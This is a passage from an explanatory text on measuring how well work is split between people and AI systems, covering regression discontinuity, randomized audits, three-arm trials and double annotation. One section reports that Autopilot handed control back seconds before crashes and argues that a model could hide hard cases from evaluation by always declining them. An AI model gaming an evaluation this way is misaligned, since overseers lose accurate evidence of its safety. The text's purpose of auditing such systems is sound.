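| Models fitted to the data | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Ensemble of several methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

Linear models failed because the chance of declining depended on distance from a boundary, a relationship that a straight line can't fit. With the ensemble, weighting alone was also valid, but its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. The doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value too often once the minimum chance of answering fell below about 20%, so a small amount of randomness may not be enough.

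Choe and colleagues also compared pairs of image classifiers on 5,000 photographs for which they had every withheld answer. For two versions of one model that declined at random by different formulas, the true difference was zero and the interval ran from −0.014 to 0.008 on the Brier score, a measure of how good the stated probabilities are. For two models whose true difference was −0.029, the interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028. In the remaining comparison, both versions declined by a fixed threshold, which breaks the second condition, yet the interval still contained the true value of zero. They attributed this to luck because the two versions declined similar images and would have done about equally well on them, which no one could have known without the withheld answers.

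### Just above and just below the threshold

A fixed threshold still allows one useful comparison, between claims just above it and claims just below it. A claim that scores 59.9 is nearly the same as one that scores 60.1, but a person handles one and the AI handles the other. If accuracy jumps at 60, the change of party is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and it dates from 1960. In *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021) describe a study of Head Start, an American social programme. In 1965 the poorest counties, about 300 of them, got help applying for its funds, and the researchers compared child mortality in counties that barely qualified for this help with those that barely missed out.

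The design needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment that changes at the cutoff, as Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, set out. Here the treatment is the choice of party. Write *S* for the score and *c* for the cutoff, with the AI handling items at or above *c*. Then

effect at the cutoff = E[*H* − *A* | *S* = *c*] = lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] − lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*].

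The first limit is people's accuracy as scores rise towards the cutoff, and the second is the AI's accuracy as scores fall towards it. A positive effect means people do better than the AI at the cutoff. The formula assumes continuity, so neither E[*H* | *S* = *s*] nor E[*A* | *S* = *s*] may jump at *c*. Nobody observes how people do on claims that score exactly 60, but if their accuracy changes smoothly, their results at 59.9 are a good substitute. There must also be items close to the cutoff on both sides.

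Suppose the insurer's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The insurer doesn't know that the AI's accuracy rises linearly from 50% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 100, or that people's accuracy rises linearly from 80% to 90% over the same range.

| Claims | People | AI | People minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained (scores below 60) | 83% | 65% (missing) | +18 |
| At the cutoff | 86% | 80% | +6 |
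| Delegated (scores of 60 or more) | 88% (missing) | 90% | −2 |

The raw record shows the AI seven points ahead, 90% to 83%. At the cutoff, people are six points ahead.

To estimate that jump, the insurer could compare claims with scores within ten points of the cutoff. In that window, people average 85.5% accuracy and the AI 82.5%. The difference is three percentage points instead of the true six because accuracy changes with the score inside the window. A narrower window reduces this error but contains fewer claims, so analysts usually fit a line to each side and compare the two lines at the cutoff. With 1,000 claims, about 100 would fall within ten points of the cutoff on each side, and the standard error of this estimate would be around ten percentage points, far too large to detect a jump of six. Estimating the jump to within three percentage points either way would take roughly 50,000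 claims.

Another version of the method assumes that chance alone decided which side of the cutoff each item in a narrow window fell on. Cattaneo and Titiunik stress that this version also requires the score to be unrelated to the outcome inside the window, which is not true of the ten-point window above.

*Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) gives a single condition that covers both random routers and fixed thresholds. The data identify an effect at an item only if the probability of assignment to the AI, averaged over items very close to it, lies strictly between 0 and 1. With a cutoff of 60, this average is one half for a claim that scores exactly 60. For a claim that scores 90, the average is 1 because all the claims near it went to the AI, so the data do not identify an effect there.

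### What can break the comparison

Cattaneo and Titiunik see the main threat as someone changing scores precisely enough to choose the treatment. An adjuster who wants to keep a claim might edit an entry until the score drops to 59, and the claims just below the cutoff would then include some that adjusters had picked for themselves. The comparison also fails if something else changes at 60. If the insurer asks for extra documents on every claim below the cutoff, the jump combines the effect of the person with the effect of the documents. Palomba and colleagues add that people may try harder on items they know the AI has passed to them.

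Several checks can expose such problems:

- The number of claims should not jump at the cutoff. A pile-up on one side suggests that somebody is adjusting scores.
- Features fixed before routing, such as the amount claimed, should not jump either.
- Accuracy should not jump at false cutoffs, such as 50 or 70, where the party stays the same.
- The estimate should survive a change in the width of the window, or the removal of the claims closest to the cutoff.

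Passing all of these checks does not prove continuity, because continuity concerns people's accuracy just above 60 and the AI's accuracy just below it, and the record contains neither.

Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, constructs a case that passes the first check but gives the wrong answer. Hospitals recalculate a patient's risk score many times and send an alert when it crosses a threshold, and some evaluations use the highest score of the stay. That score correctly identifies who had an alert, but it may have been recorded after an earlier alert changed the patient's care. In Hait's example, alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points, yet the comparison at the cutoff shows an increase of one point. The alerts raise later scores for half the patients and lower them for the other half, so the effects on the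 number of patients near the cutoff cancel out and the count stays smooth. Hait proves that an exactly smooth count does rule out this bias if alerts move scores in only one direction, but has not shown that two-way movement happens in any hospital. A router that rescores claims after work has begun could create the same problem, so it is safer to analyse the score that decided the first assignment.

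Overrides are easier to deal with. Suppose staff move some claims by hand, so that the AI handles 90% of claims just above the cutoff and 10% of those just below. Crossing the cutoff then changes who handles only 80% of claims, so a true 6-point effect on accuracy appears as a 4.8-point jump. Dividing 4.8 by 0.8 recovers the effect for the claims whose handler depended on the cutoff, provided that crossing it affects accuracy only by changing the handler and never moves a claim from the AI to a person.

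### Tests on seven deferring systems

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test deferring systems on fixed, labelled datasets, whereas a system in use gets human feedback only on the items it defers. For their second scenario, which has no replay, Palomba and colleagues applied the cutoff method to the seven systems and five datasets from their replay study. Each system scores how much better it would be to ask a person, and the researchers set thresholds on this score so that the AI handled 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of items.

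The table gives results for the most accurate system on the synthetic dataset, whose test set had about 10,000 items.

| Share handled by the AI | Team accuracy | Estimated effect of using the person at the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.6% | −35.6 |
| 30% | 87.6% | −34.4 |
| 40% | 90.0% | −34.5 (not significant) |
| 50% | 89.2% | +28.8 (not significant) |
| 60% | 85.3% | +48.5 |
| 70% | 81.4% | +43.1 |

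At the best threshold, the two parties should be equally good on the borderline items, so the effect there should be zero. The estimate changes sign between 40% and 50%, where team accuracy peaks, although the estimates on either side are large and imprecise. The dataset mixes items that suit the AI with items that suit people, which may be why the advantage changes so suddenly.

The accuracy column offers a rough check on the estimates. Raising the AI's share from 20% to 30% gave it another tenth of the items and added 3 points to team accuracy, so the AI must have been about 30 points better on those items. The estimates at the 20% and 30% cutoffs were 35.6 and 34.4 points in the AI's favour. Raising the share from 60% to 70% lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, so people must have been about 39 points better on those items. The estimates at those cutoffs were 48.5 and 43.1 points in people's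 favour. The method got the direction right and the size roughly right using only the answers an ordinary record would contain.

On the real datasets, only 13 of about 240 estimates at the cutoff were significant after the same correction for multiple hypotheses as in the replay study. Palomba and colleagues suggest two reasons. The test sets were small (about 880 X-rays, for instance), and only cases near the threshold contribute much to the estimate. On some datasets, team accuracy also barely changed with the threshold, so the true effects at the cutoff were probably small. One clear result came from the hate-speech texts, where one system's estimate was 34.8 points in people's favour when the AI handled 90% of the texts.

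Ten of the 13 significant estimates came from the galaxy images, and these are the least trustworthy. For the most accurate system on that dataset, accuracy also jumped at false cutoffs, and the number of images jumped at most of the real cutoffs. This happened because the scores were bunched around a single value, not because anyone had tampered with them. A tiny change in score could therefore go with a large change in accuracy. A team that plans to use this method should first check how its router's scores are distributed.

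### Whether to build in randomness

Choe and colleagues' method requires a model that sometimes chooses at random to answer items it would normally decline. Palomba and colleagues call that assumption "impractical/unethical" for deferring systems, which do not randomly choose the items they send to an expert.

Choe and colleagues accept that the requirement conflicts with normal practice, since a model often declines because its answer would be unsafe to use. But a company can also have its model decline in order to avoid blame. They cite an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which by their account found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash, making it look safer than it was. If a model can keep hard cases out of an evaluation by always declining them, evaluators will learn that it is dangerous only after accidents. They propose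 that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version that reveals its answer in at least an agreed fraction of the cases it would decline.

If a doctor reads the scan anyway, showing an auditor what the model would have said harms no patient, because no one acts on the model's answer. This amounts to replay on a random sample, and Palomba and colleagues assume in their first scenario that evaluators have such answers. They argue that the cutoff method is needed partly because an owner may refuse to share the answers with an outside auditor, but the proposed rule would prevent that refusal. Choe and colleagues therefore have the better argument about access to a model's answers.

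The ethical objection is much stronger when the random choice takes effect. If the insurer let the AI settle a random fifth of the claims that people now keep, it would lose about 22 correct settlements per 1,000 claims, because the AI is 18 points worse on them. Tossing a coin only for claims that score between 55 and 65 would lose about half a correct settlement per 1,000, since the parties are closely matched there and some of the switches would be improvements. Random assignment loses the most correct settlements on claims far from the threshold, where the cutoff comparison is also least informative.

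### Moving the threshold

A cutoff estimate is most useful for deciding whether to shift the threshold a little. The insurer's estimate of +6 points means that people should handle slightly more of the claims. Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 would give them 50 more claims per 1,000, on which they are five points better on average, for a gain of 2.5 correct settlements. The best threshold is 75, where the two parties are equally accurate. Despite the six-point gap at the current cutoff, moving to 75 would gain only 4.5 correct settlements per 1,000 claims, or less than half a point of overall accuracy, and the insurer might reasonably prefer to save the adjusters' time.

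The insurer could find the figure of 75 only by extending its fitted line for people into scores where it has no human answers. Records with more than one threshold make such estimates safer. If one office used a threshold of 60 and another used 80, claims scoring between them went to the AI in the first office and to people in the second. The insurer could then compare the AI with people across that range, as long as the offices had similar claims and adjusters and used the same model.

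With a single threshold, an evaluator can set a limit on how quickly accuracy changes with the score, then calculate a range for accuracy away from the cutoff. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) develops this approach for off-policy evaluation in general. The AI is right on 80% of claims at the cutoff score of 60. If its accuracy changes by no more than one percentage point per point of score, it must be between 70% and 90% at a score of 50, and between 50% and 100% at a score of 30. The range soon becomes too wide to be useful as scores move away from the cutoff, and the limit is itself an assumption.

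A cutoff estimate can't show whether delegation as a whole was worthwhile. The AI is two points better than people across all the claims it handles, so a manager who withdrew it because of the six-point jump would lose eight correct settlements per 1,000 claims.

Comparison at the cutoff cannot be used when a supervisor assigns items by judgement, because there is no score or cutoff. A model trained to predict the supervisor's choices would produce a score, but the share of items going to the AI would normally rise gradually with that score, so there would be no jump at which to compare outcomes.

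## Random assignment and randomized audit samples

When a supervisor assigns posts by judgement, there is no cutoff at which to compare the AI with the moderators, but the moderation team can create a comparison by overriding a few of the supervisor's choices at random. For example, each post the supervisor marks for the AI could have a 5% chance of going to a moderator instead. After some months, the team scores the moderators' rulings on the diverted posts. Because these posts are a random sample, they represent all the posts the supervisor meant to give the AI, including differences between posts that the supervisor noticed but never wrote down. The average score of the rulings estimates E₁[*H*], which the team can't get by replaying the AI.

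### Checking answers and changing who gives them

A reassignment audit sends a random sample of items to the other party. It is easy to confuse with a review audit, in which someone checks whether a random sample of the given answers was correct, because both can have people work on a sample of the delegated posts. In a reassignment audit, though, the moderator makes the ruling that the AI would otherwise have made, rather than grading the AI's ruling.

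| Audit | Sample | Estimates | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | AI's rulings on delegated posts | E₁[*A*] | 90% | 90% |
| Review | People's rulings on retained posts | E₀[*H*] | 80% | 80% |
| Reassignment | Delegated posts sent to people | E₁[*H*] | 95% | 80% |
| Reassignment | Retained posts sent to the AI | E₀[*A*] | 85% | 50% |

A review audit gives the same results in both worlds, so the team can't tell them apart however many reviews it collects. The team may still need reviewers to establish which rulings were right, including the moderators' rulings on diverted posts.

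It makes sense to grade the diverted and ordinary rulings together, without telling reviewers who made them. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of correct rulings and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of the AI's rulings and 80% of people's are correct, reviewers will approve 87.5% and 80% of them, respectively, so the AI's ten-point lead shrinks to 7.5 points. If reviewers know which rulings are the AI's and grade those more strictly, the measured lead could shrink further or reverse.

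The team has to plan a reassignment audit before the AI handles the posts, because it can't divert them afterward. For the retained posts, replay usually serves the same purpose with less effort. Since each diverted post still gets only one answer, the audit yields averages but doesn't reduce uncertainty about the loss on each post.

### How many items to sample

For a party that is right on a fraction *a* of items, a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of *m* if it contains about

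*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *m*²

items. At 80% accuracy, a margin of three points takes 683 items and a margin of five points takes 246. If the team has no idea what accuracy to expect, it can plan for 50%, the worst case, which takes 1,068 and 385.

The size of the whole stream hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The 246 posts would give about the same margin of error whether they came from 10,000 posts or a million. A closed batch needs fewer reviews for the same margin. For the 600 delegated posts in the example, 320 reviews would give the three-point margin.

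A sample of 246 diverted posts is enough to tell the two worlds apart. In world 2, moderators would score about 80%, give or take five points, which is below the break-even score of 90%. In world 1, they would score about 95%, with a margin of under three points. The estimate of the gain over all-human work is more precise because only 60% of posts are delegated, so a five-point error in E₁[*H*] becomes a three-point error in the gain. But if moderators' true accuracy on these posts were 88%, the team would need about 1,000 diverted posts just to get the margin down to two points. It would also need a full sample for each kind of post it wanted to judge separately, so a five-point margin in each of eight languages would take nearly 2,000 diverted posts in total.

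The formula treats the rulings as independent. If ten moderators share the 246 posts and two rulings by the same moderator have a correlation of 0.05, the sample provides only as much evidence about moderators in general as about 113 independent rulings would. Adding moderators then helps more than adding posts.

Detecting rare errors takes larger samples than people tend to expect. If the AI is wrong on 1% of its rulings, a review of 300 has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with an error rate near 1%, which on a million posts would mean 10,000 wrong rulings. After a clean sample of *n* rulings, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews.

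### Sampling some items more heavily

The team may want to know more about posts where mistakes are serious. Suppose the supervisor marks 6,000 posts for the AI in a month, and 600 of them contain possible threats of violence. The team diverts half of the possible threats and 5% of the other posts to moderators.

| | Marked for the AI | Diverted | Moderators correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threats | 600 | 300 | 210 (70%) |
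| Other posts | 5,400 | 270 | 219 (81%) |
| All | 6,000 | 570 | 429 (75%) |

The raw 75% is too low because the difficult posts make up more than half of the sample but only a tenth of the stream. Dividing each count by its sampling rate corrects this, as in off-policy evaluation: 210/0.5 + 219/0.05 = 420 + 4,380 = 4,800 of 6,000 posts, or 80%.

Sampling possible threats more heavily makes the estimate for that group more precise but the estimate for all posts less precise. A uniform sample of 570 posts would include about 57 possible threats, giving a margin of error of about 12 points for that group. Including 300 possible threats instead reduces that margin to about five points but widens the margin for all posts from 3.3 points to 4.2.

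Uncertainty about whether moderators are right is a separate reason to sample some posts at a higher rate, and doing so can improve the overall estimate too. For a fixed number of audited posts, the overall estimate is most precise when sampling rates are proportional to √(*a*(1 − *a*)), the standard deviation of the scores, where *a* is the probability that moderators are right. Posts on which moderators are right half the time should therefore be sampled at more than twice the rate of posts on which they are right 95% of the time.

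The rate can depend on anything recorded before the draw, such as the AI's confidence or the supervisor's note that a post was a close call. The team may change the rate, so the log has to include the one that applied to each post. The rate should be above zero for every kind of post.

### Knowingly using the party thought worse

In world 2, diverting 246 delegated posts to moderators would result in about 25 fewer correct rulings, and sending 246 retained posts to the AI would result in about 74 fewer. In world 1, either step would result in about 12 more. Before the audit, the team doesn't know which world it is in, which is the usual justification for randomizing. At two minutes a post, reviewing 246 posts takes only about eight hours.

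Random assignment is harder to justify when there is already good evidence about who does better. In medicine, health records and earlier trials can often predict which patients will benefit from which treatment. Wang, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, consider it debatable whether researchers may ignore those predictions and assign everyone with equal odds. There is also a practical problem, since people who expect a treatment they dislike may decline to join the trial or drop out of it.

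Unequal odds can reduce the number of cases that random assignment sends to the party likely to do worse. Some trials shift the odds towards whichever treatment has done better so far. Wang and colleagues build on a design that sets each participant's assignment probabilities from the predicted benefit and the participant's own preference, then weights the results by the inverse of those probabilities. A moderation team could similarly divert 2% of the posts on which the AI is probably much better and 20% of those on which the parties seem close. The estimate for the first group will be noisy, but the team needs it less.

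The harm from diverting an item also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. A moderator can remove missed spam an hour later, but a patient with a missed diagnosis may not get a second chance, and had no say in the random assignment. In cases like the patient's, it is better to have the second party answer without acting on the answer, which doubles the work but does not make decisions worse.

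### Recording the choice before the draw

The audit judges the supervisor's choices only because the supervisor commits to each one before the draw. Write *C* = 1 if the supervisor picks the AI for a post and *C* = 0 otherwise. The draw then decides who handles the post, with odds that may depend on *C*. Within each group, chance alone separates the posts the AI handled from those people handled, so the log now estimates all four averages:

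E[*A* | *C* = 1], E[*H* | *C* = 1], E[*A* | *C* = 0] and E[*H* | *C* = 0].

These are E₁[*A*], E₁[*H*], E₀[*A*] and E₀[*H*], and every one of the five earlier measures follows from them.

Even odds would give the most information per post, but the supervisor's choice would then have no effect on the assignment. Kido (2023), in *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, points out that when trials ask people for their preferred treatment and then assign it by fair coin toss, participants lose nothing by answering falsely. A supervisor in the same position may likewise stop thinking about the choice. The remedy is to tilt the draw towards the stated choice. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, proves that any tilt, however small, makes naming one's true favourite the best strategy. An audit that follows the supervisor's choice 95% of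 the time and overrides it 5% of the time easily meets this condition.

How the team uses the results can also change the supervisor's choices. In world 1, accuracy would rise from 86% to 91% if every post went to the party the supervisor did not pick. But a supervisor who knew about this policy, and still thought the original choices were right, could defeat it by naming the other party each time. Kido shows that when people answer strategically, the best rule gives nobody a reason to lie. In world 1, that rule would ignore the supervisor and give every post to moderators, for an accuracy of 89%.

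Supervisors may also overrule the draw. Suppose the draw sends some posts marked for the AI to moderators, and the supervisor returns 20% of them to the AI. The team should still compare the average outcome of all the posts the draw diverted with that of all the posts it left alone, then divide the difference by 0.8, as with overrides at a cutoff. If the team dropped the returned posts, the remainder would no longer be a fair sample, because the supervisor chose which ones to return. The division gives the effect for the posts the supervisor was willing to leave with moderators, but the effect for the returned posts remains unknown. Kaji uses the same division when participants may return to their stated favourite but may not switch to anything else.

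Another compromise is to randomize only when no one has a strong preference. Wang and colleagues describe medical trials that give patients with a strong preference the treatment they want and randomize the others. This makes recruitment easier, but the randomized results cover only patients without strong preferences. Similarly, if a supervisor could exempt every post they considered obvious, the audit would cover only the close calls and couldn't test the supervisor's judgment about the rest.

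### Free choice as a third arm

Asking for the choice in advance can change it, for instance when moderators pull posts from a shared queue and never formally choose anything. A design that Rücker published in 1989 avoids asking by randomizing items into three groups. One group goes entirely to one party, another goes entirely to the other party, and in the third the allocator chooses as usual.

The arm assigned to the AI estimates E[*A*], and the arm assigned to people estimates E[*H*]. The free-choice arm is an ordinary delegation record, with the share *p* that the allocator delegates, the AI's average on those items and people's average on the rest. Because chance formed the arms, the allocator would have delegated the same share of each. The AI's overall average is therefore a mixture,

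E[*A*] = *p* × E₁[*A*] + (1 − *p*) × E₀[*A*],

in which only the last average is unknown. Solving for it, and doing the same for people, gives

E₀[*A*] = (E[*A*] − *p* × E₁[*A*]) / (1 − *p*),

E₁[*H*] = (E[*H*] − (1 − *p*) × E₀[*H*]) / *p*.

Suppose the free-choice arm reproduces the 1,000-post record, with 60% of posts delegated, the AI at 90% and people at 80%. If the all-AI arm scores 74% and the all-human arm 80%, then

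E₀[*A*] = (0.74 − 0.54)/0.4 = 50% and E₁[*H*] = (0.80 − 0.32)/0.6 = 80%,

which is world 2. If the two arms score 88% and 89%, the same formulas give 85% and 95%, which is world 1.

The subtraction assumes that a party does equally well on an item whether the allocator picked that party or the draw imposed it, which randomization doesn't guarantee. The assumption is safe for the AI, but people may resent an imposed assignment. Kido recounts the old finding that participants who get a treatment they dislike try less hard. If moderators put less effort into posts they would normally hand to the AI, the all-human arm will understate how well they could do. Whether to count that as an error depends on the alternative the company has in mind, because moderators might reduce their effort just as much if it withdrew the AI for good.

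Using three arms also takes more items to estimate how well each party would have done on the other's posts. With 1,000 posts in each arm in world 2, the margin of error is about five points for people's accuracy on the delegated posts and eight for the AI's accuracy on the retained ones. The allocator would have given the AI about 600 of the posts in the all-human arm. Recording the choice first gets the same five-point margin by diverting only 246 delegated posts to people. The three arms are more efficient for judging the allocator as a whole, because the gain over random allocation can be calculated directly from the three overall scores and the share delegated, with a margin of about three points.

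### Job applicants who chose their interviewer

At least one company has used all three arms on a large scale. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

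| Arm | Applications | Job offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer | 40,103 | 3,904 | 9.73% |
| Human interviewer | 13,557 | 1,179 | 8.70% |
| Free choice | 13,396 | 1,236 | 9.23% |

Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These comparisons count all applicants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who refused to talk to an AI (about 5% of the AI interviews) and those whose call failed for technical reasons (7%).

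Offers are an imperfect measure here because the arms also differed in who judged the interview. Recruiters rated the interviews they had conducted themselves, while a recruiter who had not been on the call rated each AI interview. Recruiters rated the AI's interviews higher, and part of this difference could reflect the change of judge. Job retention is less open to that objection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, also cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

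In the free-choice arm, 78% of those who made a choice chose the AI. They had lower test scores than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. A firm that recorded only free choices would therefore have compared weaker applicants interviewed by the AI with stronger ones interviewed by people. For *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) preregistered a comparison between the choosers and applicants randomly assigned the same type of interviewer. The test-score gaps in that comparison pointed the same way, but three of the four were no longer significant after adjusting for applicants' characteristics.

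Subtracting the offers in the other two arms from the experiment's total of 6,319 gives the number in the free-choice arm, which allows a rough version of the lottery test. If 78% of applicants had been randomly assigned to the AI and 22% to people, about 9.5% would have received offers. The actual rate was about 0.3 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.55 points, so there is no sign that applicants tended to choose the interviewer more likely to get them hired. Estimating how applicants who chose the AI would have done with a human interviewer would also require separate offer rates for those who chose the AI and those who chose a person. The main text breaks down test scores and offer acceptances this way, and the acceptance rates were almost identical.

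The way the firm asked may have affected the 78%. Applicants who came in person told a recruiter their choice, and 69% chose the AI. Among those who applied remotely, anyone who didn't respond in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to choose. In that group, 82% chose the AI. Convenience probably mattered too, since the AI was available at any hour. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists convenience among the researchers' explanations, along with a sense that the AI was fairer and more standardized.

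The abstract of the updated July 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes only the two assigned arms and adds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. A separate paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi examines the free-choice arm. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, it treats an applicant's choice as a signal of ability. In the paper's model, a firm that offers a choice but ignores what it reveals hires more people, including more poor matches. A firm that uses the information makes better hires, but weaker applicants are worse off.

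That conflict of interest limits what we can learn about delegation from the experiment. An applicant wants an offer and the firm wants a good employee, whereas a supervisor dividing posts is at least supposed to want what the company wants. The applicants were also choosing who would interview them, not delegating their own work.

### Coding tasks with and without AI

Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, come closer to people deciding about their own work. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Across 246 tasks, developers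 took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

Developers in the AI-allowed condition could use any tool or none, so it resembles a free-choice arm. The AI-disallowed condition resembles the arm assigned to people, and no arm had the AI work alone. The trial thus measured something like the gain over all-human work, in hours instead of accuracy, and found that allowing AI slowed developers down. It also tested how well they chose when to use AI. They chose badly, since permission to use the tools should not have slowed them down if they had known when to avoid them. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

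The result applies to tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and AI has improved a lot since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Allowing AI changed task time by an estimated −18% for the original developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%).

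METR judged these figures to be unreliable estimates of the true effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

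Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Ten take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI, and the other 90 take two hours each either way. All 100 would take 380 hours by hand and 200 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the 90, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving. METR thinks its estimates understate the benefit of AI for this reason, and believes that developers were gaining more from it by early 2026 than a year before.

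Developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Losing tasks after assignment is a more serious problem than withholding tasks, because it undermines the comparison even among submitted tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Items that never reach the draw

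Randomization makes the two groups comparable within the pool of items that people submit. It provides no information about the items they withhold, which tend to be those on which the parties differ most. This is less of a problem for a moderation queue than for a developer's task list, because users decide which posts to report. But a supervisor can still handle a post outside the system if they know that marking it for the AI may send it to a tired moderator.

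If the team logs the exempt items, it can more easily limit the error they introduce. Suppose the supervisor exempts 100 of the 600 delegated posts from the audit, and a large audit of the other 500 shows that moderators would get 80% of them right. Moderators might get anywhere from none to all of the exempt posts right, so their accuracy on all 600 lies between 67% and 83%. Even the upper figure is below the AI's 90%, so the team can still conclude that delegation helped. With 400 exempt posts, the range would be 27% to 93%, and the team could not draw that conclusion because moderators might be more accurate than the AI.

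METR proposes several changes to its own design. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could lead developers to submit all their tasks. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, which would prevent withholding, but the results would then describe tasks the researchers picked. A third option is to randomize whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but it gives developers more reason to refuse to take part and needs many more people for the same precision. Tasks set by researchers are also less suited to auditing delegation, because they can show which party is better on those tasks but reveal little about how well someone divides the work that actually comes in.

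METR also plans to use observational data, tests of AI agents working alone, and questionnaires. Questionnaires are easy to run, and METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. But the developers in the first trial had overestimated their own gain by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who knew that result, gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group in the survey. METR also expects randomized trials to require more effort as AI improves, because each task randomly assigned to a person working without AI will take more extra work. A company that wants to know how its people would do on delegated work will therefore need the least effort if it starts sampling early.

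## Double annotation: having both parties answer the same items

Random assignment shows how each party would do on average, but every item still gets only one answer. In double annotation, the person and the AI answer the same item independently. Once the evaluator knows the correct answers, each item falls into one of four groups: both parties were right, only the AI, only the person, or neither. The per-item loss depends on the sizes of these groups, which can't be determined from each party's average accuracy.

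In world 2, the per-item loss could have been anywhere from 0 to 14 points, given the averages. Suppose the moderation team gets both answers for all 1,000 posts.

| World 2 | Both right | Only the AI right | Only people right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 delegated posts | 450 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 retained posts | 176 | 24 | 144 | 56 |

The allocator sent 54 posts to a party that got them wrong when the other would have got them right (30 delegated and 24 retained). The per-item loss is 5.4 points, and a perfect allocator would have reached 91.4%. No allocation could have helped on another 86 posts, which both parties got wrong.

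Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from both people and Anthropic's Sonnet model to 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on tasks such as spotting deception by an AI model. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Given only those two figures, the accuracy from making the best choice of party for each question could be anywhere from 65.3% to 100%. The paired answers show that it was 78.0%. People alone were right on 12.7% of the questions, Sonnet alone on 15.5%, and neither on 22%. Assuming independent mistakes would have given 87%, which is too high because people and Sonnet tended to get the same questions wrong.

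We can learn little about ordinary work from these shares, because the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. They also used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that this kind of voting raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%. A team that gives each post to one moderator should therefore compare the AI with one moderator's answers.

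As with the model routers discussed earlier, routing rules fell far short of the best choice in hindsight. Shi and colleagues tried them in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even the rule that scored best on the test questions in each combination averaged 0.3 points less than the better party alone.

### Which items to answer twice

Having both parties answer every item doubles the work, but not all of the extra answers have to come from people. Moderators have already ruled on the retained posts, so the team only needs to run the AI on them. The delegated posts need new human answers, but a random sample is enough. If moderators answer 246 delegated posts and are right where the AI is wrong on about 5% of them, the margin of error on that 5% is 2.7 points. Since 60% of posts are delegated, this adds 1.6 points of uncertainty to the overall loss.

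A reassignment audit can supply the same sample if the team also runs the AI on each post that the draw diverted to a moderator. Each of those posts then has an answer from both the moderator and the AI.

The team may prefer to sample more of the posts on which the AI was unsure. Suppose it has 5,000 delegated posts, 500 of them uncertain, and moderators answer 250 uncertain posts and 250 confident ones. The moderators are right and the AI is wrong on 40 of the uncertain posts and five of the confident ones. The sample covers one in two uncertain posts and one in 18 confident ones, so moderators would have corrected the AI on about 80 + 90 = 170 of all delegated posts, or 3.4%. The estimate for confident posts is rough because it is based on only five corrections. But a team that sampled only uncertain posts would have no estimate for the confident ones, which may contain more than half of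 the mistakes that moderators could have corrected.

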